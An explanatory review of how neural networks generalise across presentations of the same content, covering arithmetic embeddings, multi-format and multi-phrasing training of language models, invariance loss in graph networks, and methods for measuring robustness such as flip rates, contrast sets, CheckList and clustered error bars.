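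One-layer networks trained on numbers of 1 to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on 200-digit sums over eight runs. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135. In each run, though, Cho and colleagues chose the version of the network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. Someone without long examples to guide that choice might get worse results. Networks with two to five layers did about as well as those with one. With six layers, the median fell to 68.3%, although the best runs were nearly perfect.

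*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abacus embeddings, which number each digit from the start of its own number. With the units digit written first, the example 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 356 + 94 = 207. The units digits 3, 9 and 2 then all have label 1, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 all have label 2, without any padding. In the usual digit order, the 6 in 653 and the 4 in 49 would both have label 1 despite their different place values.

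Networks with these embeddings, trained on 20-digit numbers, reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Reusing the same layers several times and feeding the original input back into later layers also appear to have contributed to that figure. McLeish and colleagues also report improvements in multiplication and sorting.

Both designs depend on a program that finds the numbers and labels their digits before the network receives them, but in ordinary text, finding the numbers is part of the problem. The labels also don't help a network read letters in place of digits or understand a differently worded question.

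The layout of the digits still matters. Cho and colleagues trained separate one-layer networks on several layouts. On 200-digit sums, accuracy was 97.7% with padding and a reversed answer, 5.6% with padding and the usual digit order, and zero without padding. A six-layer network reached 94.5% without padding when the answer was reversed, so the best layout depends on the network. They tested each network only on the layout it was trained on, so these figures don't measure whether it could switch to another.

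Shintani later tested simplified versions of both designs on a wider layout than the one used in training, and they got almost nothing right. Those networks had trained on only one width, whereas Cho and colleagues trained on every length from 1 to 30 digits. Labels that match place values may therefore still require training on several widths, though the much smaller size of Shintani's networks could also explain the failure.

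### Several question formats in training

Training on both layouts helped Shintani's networks far more than any position scheme did. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to pretrained language models. They collected 11,842 multiple-choice questions and used language models to rewrite each one as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open-ended question. Each format had three wordings. They kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set, so the test questions were new.

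A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. The table gives results in per cent for GLM4-9B, which has 9 billion parameters.

| Training data | Solved in any format | Solved in all four | Solved open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 76.7 | 12.1 | 26.6 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 26.6 |
| Random 30% of questions in all formats | 90.4 | 17.0 | 30.7 |
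| Most format-sensitive 30% in all formats | 90.2 | 17.8 | 30.7 |
| Every question in all formats | 92.2 | 19.6 | 34.2 |

The multiple-choice training used as many examples as each 30% mixture. It raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but left the share solved in all four formats unchanged. Format variety therefore explains the improvement better than the amount of training.

Liu and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the share of questions a model solves in all four formats by the share it solves in at least one. This ratio rose from 15.8% to 21.3% with full multi-format training. Guessing lowers the ratio, because a model that guesses on true/false questions will get at least two of three right about half the time. Open-ended questions are harder to guess. Of the questions GLM4-9B solved in open-ended form, it solved about 45% in all four formats before training, 57%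 after full multi-format training, and still about 45% after multiple-choice training.

Some of the remaining inconsistency is not a failure of invariance. These formats differ in difficulty as well as presentation, since recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it, and human annotators judged that only 91.7% of the rewrites kept the original answer.

The test used new questions but the same four formats as training, so it doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other formats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, full training raised accuracy by 1.2 points on open-ended questions and by less on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Extra multiple-choice training did slightly better on those two formats but made open-ended answers worse.

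Full conversion requires four times as many training examples as multiple choice alone. Converting only the most format-sensitive 10% requires 1.3 times as many and gave about 63% of the gain in questions solved in all four formats. The larger GLM4-32B scored 28.9% on the ratio before this training, making it more robust than GLM4-9B was afterward. Full training raised GLM4-32B to 33.3%. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, from 10.0% to 14.9%.

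### Conflicting updates from different phrasings

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), compares several ways to train on differently worded prompts. Sadrieh trained all the weights of two small models and trained two 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a fixed network. Training used 48 datasets, and testing used 11 others with different tasks and prompt templates.

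The simplest method trains the model on a shuffled mix of examples in all their phrasings. A second adds a consistency loss on the model's output probabilities. A third adds a *contrastive loss*, which pulls together the internal vectors for two phrasings of the same example and pushes apart those for different examples.

Sadrieh also examined the gradients, which determine how each parameter changes in a training step. Each phrasing of the same batch of examples gives its own gradient. For 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings pushed the parameter in opposite directions. The figure was 63% for the parameters trained in Llama3.1-8B, and Sadrieh did not measure it for the Qwen models.

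The 57% figure overstates the conflict. It includes every parameter where even one phrasing disagrees with the others, so it increases with the number of phrasings. With five phrasings, about the average here, random signs would produce a conflict in 1 − 2/2⁵, or 94%, of parameters. The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they mostly pointed in similar directions.

Averaging the gradients reduced their size by 19.7%, which Sadrieh treats as a harm caused by the conflict. If n gradients have equal length and average cosine similarity c, their average has √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n) times that length. For n = 5 and c = 0.54, the average is about 20% shorter, so the reduction follows from the cosine similarity and isn't separate evidence of interference. The reduction may not be harmful, because the parts that cancel are those that differ between phrasings, and some of these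 may be the phrasing-specific habits that the training is supposed to avoid.

The proposed repair, *gradient merging*, keeps only updates that agree in sign. Suppose three phrasings give one parameter gradients of +3, +1 and −2. The ordinary average is 0.67. One version, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest 20% of values in each gradient, then finds which sign has the larger total. If all three values survive, the positive total is larger, so Prompt-TIES averages +3 and +1 to get 2. Storing a separate gradient for each phrasing increases memory use. The method also makes some updates larger, and Sadrieh didn't tune the learning rate for it separately.

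The first number in each cell of the table is the average score on the test tasks, out of 100, based on overlap with the correct text. The second is the variance of an example's score across phrasings, calculated only for examples the model solved in at least one phrasing. Lower variance means more consistent scores.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
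| One phrasing | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
| Shuffled phrasings | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Consistency loss | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| Contrastive loss | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

Gradient merging roughly halved the variance in the two small models but scored modestly lower on average than shuffling. It had no clear advantage in the larger models. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates can't be merged parameter by parameter in the same way, and advises caution about Qwen3-8B because its output layer was not trained.

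The improvement in the small models depends heavily on the scoring method. When Sadrieh used log-likelihood scoring, variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 in Llama3.2-1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with shuffling. Sadrieh reasonably objects that this scoring hides differences in the text a model would write, but merging may have made the written answers more consistent without making the underlying choice much more stable. The significance tests resample test examples, not training runs, so they don't cover differences between random seeds.

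### Why trained consistency did not carry over

The consistency loss did reduce differences between phrasings on new examples of the training tasks. Sadrieh measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For Llama3.2-1B, the divergence averaged 0.024 with the consistency loss and 0.032 with shuffling alone. On the test tasks, it was slightly higher with the consistency loss (0.088) than with shuffling alone (0.084).

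The loss compares outputs only for the tasks and phrasings in the training data, so it doesn't constrain the model's behaviour on others. Among the methods that used several phrasings, low divergence went with low variance on the training tasks, but the two had little relation on the test tasks.

Sadrieh's test changed the tasks and the templates together, so we can't tell which change prevented the transfer. Testing familiar tasks with new templates would help separate the two effects. The consistency loss did work for Llama3.1-8B, giving it the lowest variance on the test tasks of any method. Sadrieh chose the strength of the penalty using only Llama3.2-1B, and different settings might have suited the Qwen models better.

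The contrastive loss was also flawed because it compared internal vectors at the last token of the correct answer, which a model doesn't have when it starts to answer a real question. In Llama3.2-1B, vectors for the same example were more similar than those for different examples by 0.78 at that token, but by only 0.21 at the end of the prompt.

Sadrieh then applied the loss at the end of the prompt in the two small models. The difference in similarity there rose to 0.61 in both, but variance did not improve, and average scores fell by 0.4 points for Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B. Making the internal vectors more alike was therefore not enough to make the answers more consistent.

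### Learning to ignore changes that matter

A model can also become invariant to changes that should affect its answer. Moskalev and colleagues found that a penalty on rotated digits lowered both sensitivity and accuracy. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) reports a loss of sensitivity that accuracy on ordinary inputs did not reveal.

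Their task was to find the *minimum spanning tree* of a weighted graph, which is the set of edges that connects all the nodes with the smallest total weight. An edge is left out exactly when it is the heaviest on some cycle. Attaching a second graph through a single new edge creates no cycle that includes an original edge, so every original edge keeps its correct label, in the tree or out of it.

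Attaching the second graph through two edges can change the answer. Suppose an edge of weight 5 joins nodes A and B and belongs to the minimum spanning tree. The second graph has an edge of weight 3 between nodes C and D, and we attach it through A–C, with weight 1, and D–B, with weight 2. The four edges form a cycle, and A–B is the heaviest, so A–B must leave the tree. If we had attached the second graph only through A–C, A–B would have stayed.

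Dong and Qin trained graph transformers on 16-node graphs and tested them with 16-node attachments. Some training methods included graphs with one-edge attachments and their correct labels. Others penalised changes in the predictions for the original edges, or used a contrastive loss to keep the internal vectors for those edges similar. No training example contained an attachment that changed the answer.

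Two tests measured sensitivity. The first used two-edge attachments that changed the label of an original edge. The second attached nothing and lowered the weight of an existing edge enough to bring it into the tree. The table gives averages over three seeds at the stronger setting for each added loss.

| Training | Wrongly changed after one-edge attachment | Responded to two-edge attachment | Responded to weight change |
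|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Attached graphs with labels | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Attached graphs and penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Contrastive loss | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% |

All these networks had almost the same accuracy on unedited graphs, but training had made them much less likely to respond when an attachment changed the answer. Even training on correctly labelled attachments without a penalty had this effect, so penalties are not its only cause. A researcher who checked only accuracy, one-edge attachments and weight changes would miss the effect and conclude that the training had improved invariance without any drawback.

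The model trained with attached graphs and the penalty made 2.35 fewer unwanted changes per 100 harmless attachments but missed 28.7 more necessary changes per 100 harmful ones. If both kinds of error count equally, this training reduces total errors only when fewer than about one attachment in 13 changes the answer.

Dong and Qin suggest that the networks learned to respond less to attached material in general, which is one way to satisfy the training objectives. But their two sensitivity tests also differ in other ways, since the two-edge attachments used unusually light connecting edges and the researchers kept only cases in which the answer changed. The results show that the choice of test can hide the loss of sensitivity, but they don't establish which feature of the attachments the networks learned to ignore.

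On larger graphs, with 64 nodes in both the original graph and the attachment, training with attached graphs and the penalty lowered the response to two-edge attachments from 69.7% to 33.9% and the response to weight changes from 95.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy on unedited graphs of this size also fell across the invariance methods, so the damage was visible without a special test.

The task doesn't require this trade-off. Dong and Qin split each graph into *blocks*, pieces that stay connected if any one node is removed, and ran the ordinarily trained network on each block separately. A one-edge attachment leaves the original blocks unchanged, so the network receives the same inputs for them. This removed every unwanted change on the 16-node graphs, while the response to two-edge attachments was 98.1% and accuracy stayed the same. Like averaging over rewritings, the method needs no retraining, but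 it works only when we know how to divide the problem.

Splitting the graph did not fully repair the networks trained for invariance. For the network trained with attached graphs and the penalty, the response to two-edge attachments rose only from 68.9% to 73.4%, so most of the lost response was still due to its weights. Dong and Qin propose training on attachments that change the answer, but did not test this. Networks trained that way might still ignore other kinds of change that matter.

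## How to test the two kinds of generalisation separately

We have to vary content and presentation separately to find out whether new content or a new presentation makes a network fail. Test items then fall into four groups, depending on whether training included their content and whether it included their presentation. This table gives invented accuracies for a network trained on half the pairs for addition modulo 97, with every expression starting at index 0.

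| | Seen presentation (index 0) | Unseen presentation (index 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen pairs | 100% | 62% |
| Unseen pairs | 96% | 41% |

The 100% is the network's accuracy on its training data, and the 96% is its in-distribution accuracy. The network gets 62% of practised sums right when they are moved to a new position. The 41% is its accuracy when both the sums and the position are new, so we can't tell from that figure alone which change caused the errors.

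At the familiar position, accuracy is 4 points lower on new pairs than on practised ones. Moving the practised sums to index 8 lowers accuracy by 38 points, and new content can't explain that loss. Moving the new pairs lowers it by 55 points. A simple model treats reading the expression and adding as two steps that fail independently. If the network reads 62% of expressions correctly at index 8 and adds 96% of new pairs correctly, this model predicts about 60% accuracy on the moved new pairs, but the actual accuracy is 41%. One possible reason for the gap is that the network recognises some familiar pairs even when it misreads part of the expression.

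The experiments with the largest failures cover only part of this table. Yudin drew the pairs for his position test at random, so his results mix the two rows, and Shintani's layout test covers only sums from training. For most pretrained models, outsiders don't know which cell a question belongs in.

Training on several presentations adds a fifth case. A network may have seen 12 + 90 at index 0 and other sums at index 8, but never 12 + 90 at index 8. Testing it on this combination shows whether what it learned about a sum at one position transfers to another trained position, which is easier than generalising to an untrained one.

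### What each measure misses

Suppose every test item appears in the same four presentations. Mean accuracy is the average over all the answers, and worst-presentation accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any one presentation. The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes at least once across the four. A stricter measure counts only the items that the model answers correctly in all four presentations. The table gives these measures, in per cent, for four invented networks for addition modulo 97.

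| Behaviour of the network | Mean | Worst | Flip rate | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong in one presentation, otherwise right | 75 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Same wrong answers to a quarter of the items everywhere | 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| One error on every item, spread evenly over presentations | 75 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Always answers 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mean accuracy is the same for the first three networks, although they behave very differently. Worst-presentation accuracy identifies the network that fails in one presentation, but it doesn't distinguish errors on the same items in every presentation from errors scattered over all items. The flip rate distinguishes these, but a network that always answers 5 gets a perfect score. The share of items answered correctly in all four presentations doesn't distinguish complete failure in one presentation from occasional failures in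 each. Accuracy for each presentation and the flip rate together distinguish all four networks.

Worst-presentation accuracy also tends to be biased downward, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a network's true accuracy is 97% at each of seven positions and we test 100 sums at each, the lowest observed score will average about 94.5%. We can avoid this bias by using half the items to find the worst position and the other half to measure accuracy there.

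A flip rate needs a baseline when the model's output is partly random, since two runs on an identical input can also disagree. Mohammad and colleagues found that more than 80% of the instability in the classifiers they tested came from random variation between seeds. After they separated out this variation, harmless changes to the text accounted for changed verdicts in 5.0% of cases for one existing classifier and 7.4% for their own, compared with the more than 25% they had predicted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ when nothing has changed.

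Differences between logits, the raw scores for each answer, can reveal sensitivity that hasn't yet changed an answer, but the size of those differences can mislead. If the scores for two possible answers change from (5, 1) to (8, 4), the probabilities stay the same, but the mean squared difference is 9. If they change from (5.0, 4.9) to (4.9, 5.0), the answer flips, but the mean squared difference is only 0.01.

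Comparing probabilities removes the first problem but still gives a high score to a network that ignores its input. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and measured how far each set of output probabilities was from the average over all rotations (*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, 2022). By this measure, untrained networks were far more invariant than trained ones. Kvinge and colleagues suspect this is because untrained networks respond little to any input.

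### Whether errors fall on the same items

The share of items a model gets right in every presentation is more informative when we compare it with the share expected if errors were independent. Yudin's position-trained network got all four variants right for 94.2% of pairs, whereas independent errors at 96.5% accuracy would give 0.965⁴, or 86.7%. At that accuracy, the lowest possible share is 86%, when no pair has more than one error, and the highest is 96.5%, when the same pairs fail in all four variants.

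At 96.5% accuracy, there are 14 errors per 100 pairs across the four variants. If the errors were independent, they would fall on about 13 of those pairs, roughly one each. They actually fall on only 5.8 pairs per 100, an average of 2.4 errors each.

If every pair with an error failed in all its variants, the 14 errors would cover only 3.5 pairs rather than 5.8. At least 3.1 of the 5.8 pairs must therefore have both right and wrong answers, so the flip rate is between 3.1% and 5.8%.

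This calculation depends heavily on the 96.5%, which was measured on a separate evaluation, not on the four variants. If the network were right 98.5% of the time on each variant, independent errors would also give about 94%. It averaged 97.7% at the five positions tested inside its trained range, which would give 91.1%. Overlapping errors are still the more likely explanation, but a firm conclusion would require measuring the network's accuracy on each variant with the same pairs.

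### Designing the test

The test first needs evidence that the change preserves the correct answer. For arithmetic, a program can read each rendered expression, check the two numbers and catch any expression cut off by the end of the input window. People need to check reworded questions. The expected answer also has to keep the same format, or the scoring program has to accept every correct form.

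Only one factor should change at a time, so a position test that adds filler before the expression also needs a control with the same filler after it. A test that changes both position and wording should also include each change alone.

Every presentation should use the same items. Yudin drew a new set of 100 pairs for each position, so we can't tell from his accuracies which answers changed. Using the same items also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a network gets 388 of 400 sums right in one layout and 376 in another. If we treat these as separate samples, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 1.5 points. If we know that 14 sums were right only in the first layout and 2 only in the second, the standard error falls to about 1.0 point.

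Evaluations should report accuracy separately for each position or format, because an average can hide a sharp boundary between success and failure. Tests just beyond the trained range are especially useful for locating that boundary. Yudin's training expressions started at indices 10 to 70. Starting "12+90" at index 9 puts only its first digit at an index where training never put a digit, and starting it at index 71 does the same to only its last digit. Moving the expression further out one index at a time would show how many unfamiliar combinations of digit and position the network can handle.

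The content split also needs checking, because high held-out accuracy is weak evidence of a general procedure if a simple program, such as Shintani's table of column rules, solves every held-out item.

Some edits should change the answer, so that a network can't pass by ignoring changes. Replacing "12+90" with "13+90" should change the answer from 5 to 6. Dong and Qin's graph networks lost their response to one kind of necessary change but kept it for another, so a single kind of edit isn't enough. Mohammad and colleagues combine the rate V of wrongly changed verdicts with the rate S of correct responses to answer-changing edits:

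2(1 − V)S / ((1 − V) + S).

A classifier that always gives the same verdict has V = 0 and S = 0, so it scores zero. With V = 0.05 and S = 0.70, the score is 0.81. The full measure also multiplies this score by the share of cases in which the classifier gives a verdict. The combined score is convenient for ranking, but V and S are more useful separately because a model can improve one while worsening the other.

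### How many items and seeds

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For a network with 96.5% accuracy on 400 pairs, as in Yudin's main evaluation, this gives

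√(0.965 × 0.035 / 400) = 0.0092,

so the interval runs from 94.7% to 98.3%.

The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives a standard error of zero. In that case, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3/n. If none of 2,000 graphs produces a changed answer, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

Several versions of one question aren't independent. If we test 100 sums at seven positions, we get 700 answers, but a model may get a hard sum wrong at all seven. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for the correlation between related answers. One of his examples is a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while the clustered version gave 1.62, which is 1.9 times as large. If the model's result on each question had been the same in all ten languages,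 the clustered error would have been √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

The same problem affects confidence intervals computed by resampling the test data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, to avoid it. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for clustered and paired calculations on evaluation results.

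None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs, because extra test items give more information only about the networks already trained. Suppose one in five training runs produces a network that fails in the new presentation. With three seeds, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.8³, or 51%. It takes 14 seeds to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one. Published results should therefore give the score for each seed as well as the average, particularly when some networks succeed and others fail.

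### Metamorphic tests, CheckList and contrast sets

Software engineers developed a similar approach for programs whose output is hard to verify. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking that no shorter path exists may be impractical, but in a network without one-way links, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, at least one must be wrong. A required relationship like this between outputs is called a *metamorphic relation*.

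*Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) mentions a fault in Google's map navigation that testers exposed by swapping the origin and destination. But a program that made the same mistake in both directions would pass this test.

A metamorphic relation can also require the output to change. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a faulty program searches for numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but an error in how it divides the list prevents it from finding the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40. Chen and colleagues' method uses the correct result for 25 to choose these neighbours as the next tests, which should return fifth and seventh place.

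Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought these ideas to language processing with a method called CheckList. It has three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples with known answers to check one ability, such as understanding negation.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the prediction alone, such as replacing one place name with another in a review.
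- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a message about an airline, for example, should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

The last two types don't need labelled examples, because they compare a model's predictions with each other.

One of their results shows why invariance tests should be run alongside correctness tests. They tested a RoBERTa model that had 91.3% accuracy at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Swapping which question came first changed its prediction in only 2.2% of cases, so it was nearly invariant to that swap. But it failed every test where the words within equivalent questions were ordered differently, as in "Are tigers heavier than insects?" and "What is heavier, insects or tigers?" *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) later adapted CheckList's edits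 for large language models.

*Contrast sets* focus on edits that should change the answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually changing the correct label. A model has *contrast consistency* on an example if it gets the original and all its edited versions right. The table shows three of the results, in per cent.

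| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Statements about two images, true or false | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

For film reviews, each set contained one original and one edited review. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, and the model made at least one error on 22.2% of pairs, so it was almost never wrong on both. There are only two labels, and the reviews in a pair have opposite ones, so a model that gets exactly one right has given both the same label. The model therefore seems to have missed the edit in about 22% of pairs. Errors on the same items suggest consistency when an edit should preserve the answer, but errors that don't overlap suggest insensitivity when an edit should reverse it.

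The edited reviews were not much harder for people. Gardner and colleagues scored 94.3% on a sample of original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, and the researchers who answered were not the ones who had edited. On one reading task, human performance fell more, from 95.2 to 88.4, so some edits may have added difficulty or ambiguity. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model handles every similar example correctly. Invariance tests have the same limit unless they cover the whole orbit.

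### What internal analysis adds

Output tests can't always show what a network represents internally. Suppose one network converts "12+90" to the internal value 5 wherever the expression starts, then outputs that value. Another stores the pair (5, 8) when the expression starts at index 8 and (5, 0) when it starts at index 0, but its last step uses only the first number. Both networks always produce the same outputs, so their accuracy, flip rates and logits are identical, even though only the first has an internal representation that is invariant to position.

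*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) makes this argument precise. It writes a network as f(x) = u(h(x)), where h produces the internal representation and u turns it into a prediction. Many pairs of h and u can produce the same f, and the paper calls the set of all such pairs a *fiber*. The predictions determine a property of the representation only if that property is the same for every pair in the fiber. For any extra information q(x), we can replace h(x) with (h(x), q(x)) and have the prediction step ignore q(x). The predictions stay the same, but the representation may no longer be invariant.

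Sevetlidis showed this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. He added information to a network's representation about how each image had been transformed, without changing any of the network's predictions. The accuracy of a small classifier trained to identify the transformation from that representation then rose from 59.5% to 79.1%.

The result is an exact but deliberately constructed counterexample, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces networks with unused information about presentation. The conclusion also depends on which networks we allow. If the last step always turns different internal representations into different outputs, equal outputs must come from equal representations, and we can infer internal invariance from the predictions. A classifier's last step usually doesn't meet this condition, because many internal vectors lead to the same label.

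Internal measurements of invariance depend on the metric and the layer. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary image networks and ten with built-in rotation symmetry, all with more than 98% accuracy on rotated digits. The networks with built-in symmetry had more invariant representations than the ordinary ones when measured by the distance between internal vectors, but less invariant ones when measured by the vectors' directions alone. In the ordinary networks, invariance seemed to arise mainly in the final layers.

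Finding information about presentation inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Sevetlidis also compared networks that classify birds photographed against land or water. With one training method, a small classifier's accuracy at identifying the background fell from 88.7% to 85.5%. But the network's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background didn't improve, averaging 54.5% compared with 59.0% for ordinary training. The networks had similar overall accuracy but differed in some predictions, and results on the hardest group varied considerably between seeds.

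Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by changing its internal vectors and observing the answer. In Yudin's position-trained network, for example, they could record the vectors for the digits of "12+90" at index 16 after the first layer, insert them in place of the digit vectors for "40+31" at index 64, and run the second layer. If the answer changed from 71 to 5, the second layer could use digits from either position in the same way. If it changed to something else, the network's correct answers at the two positions would probably rely on different internal representations of the same digits.
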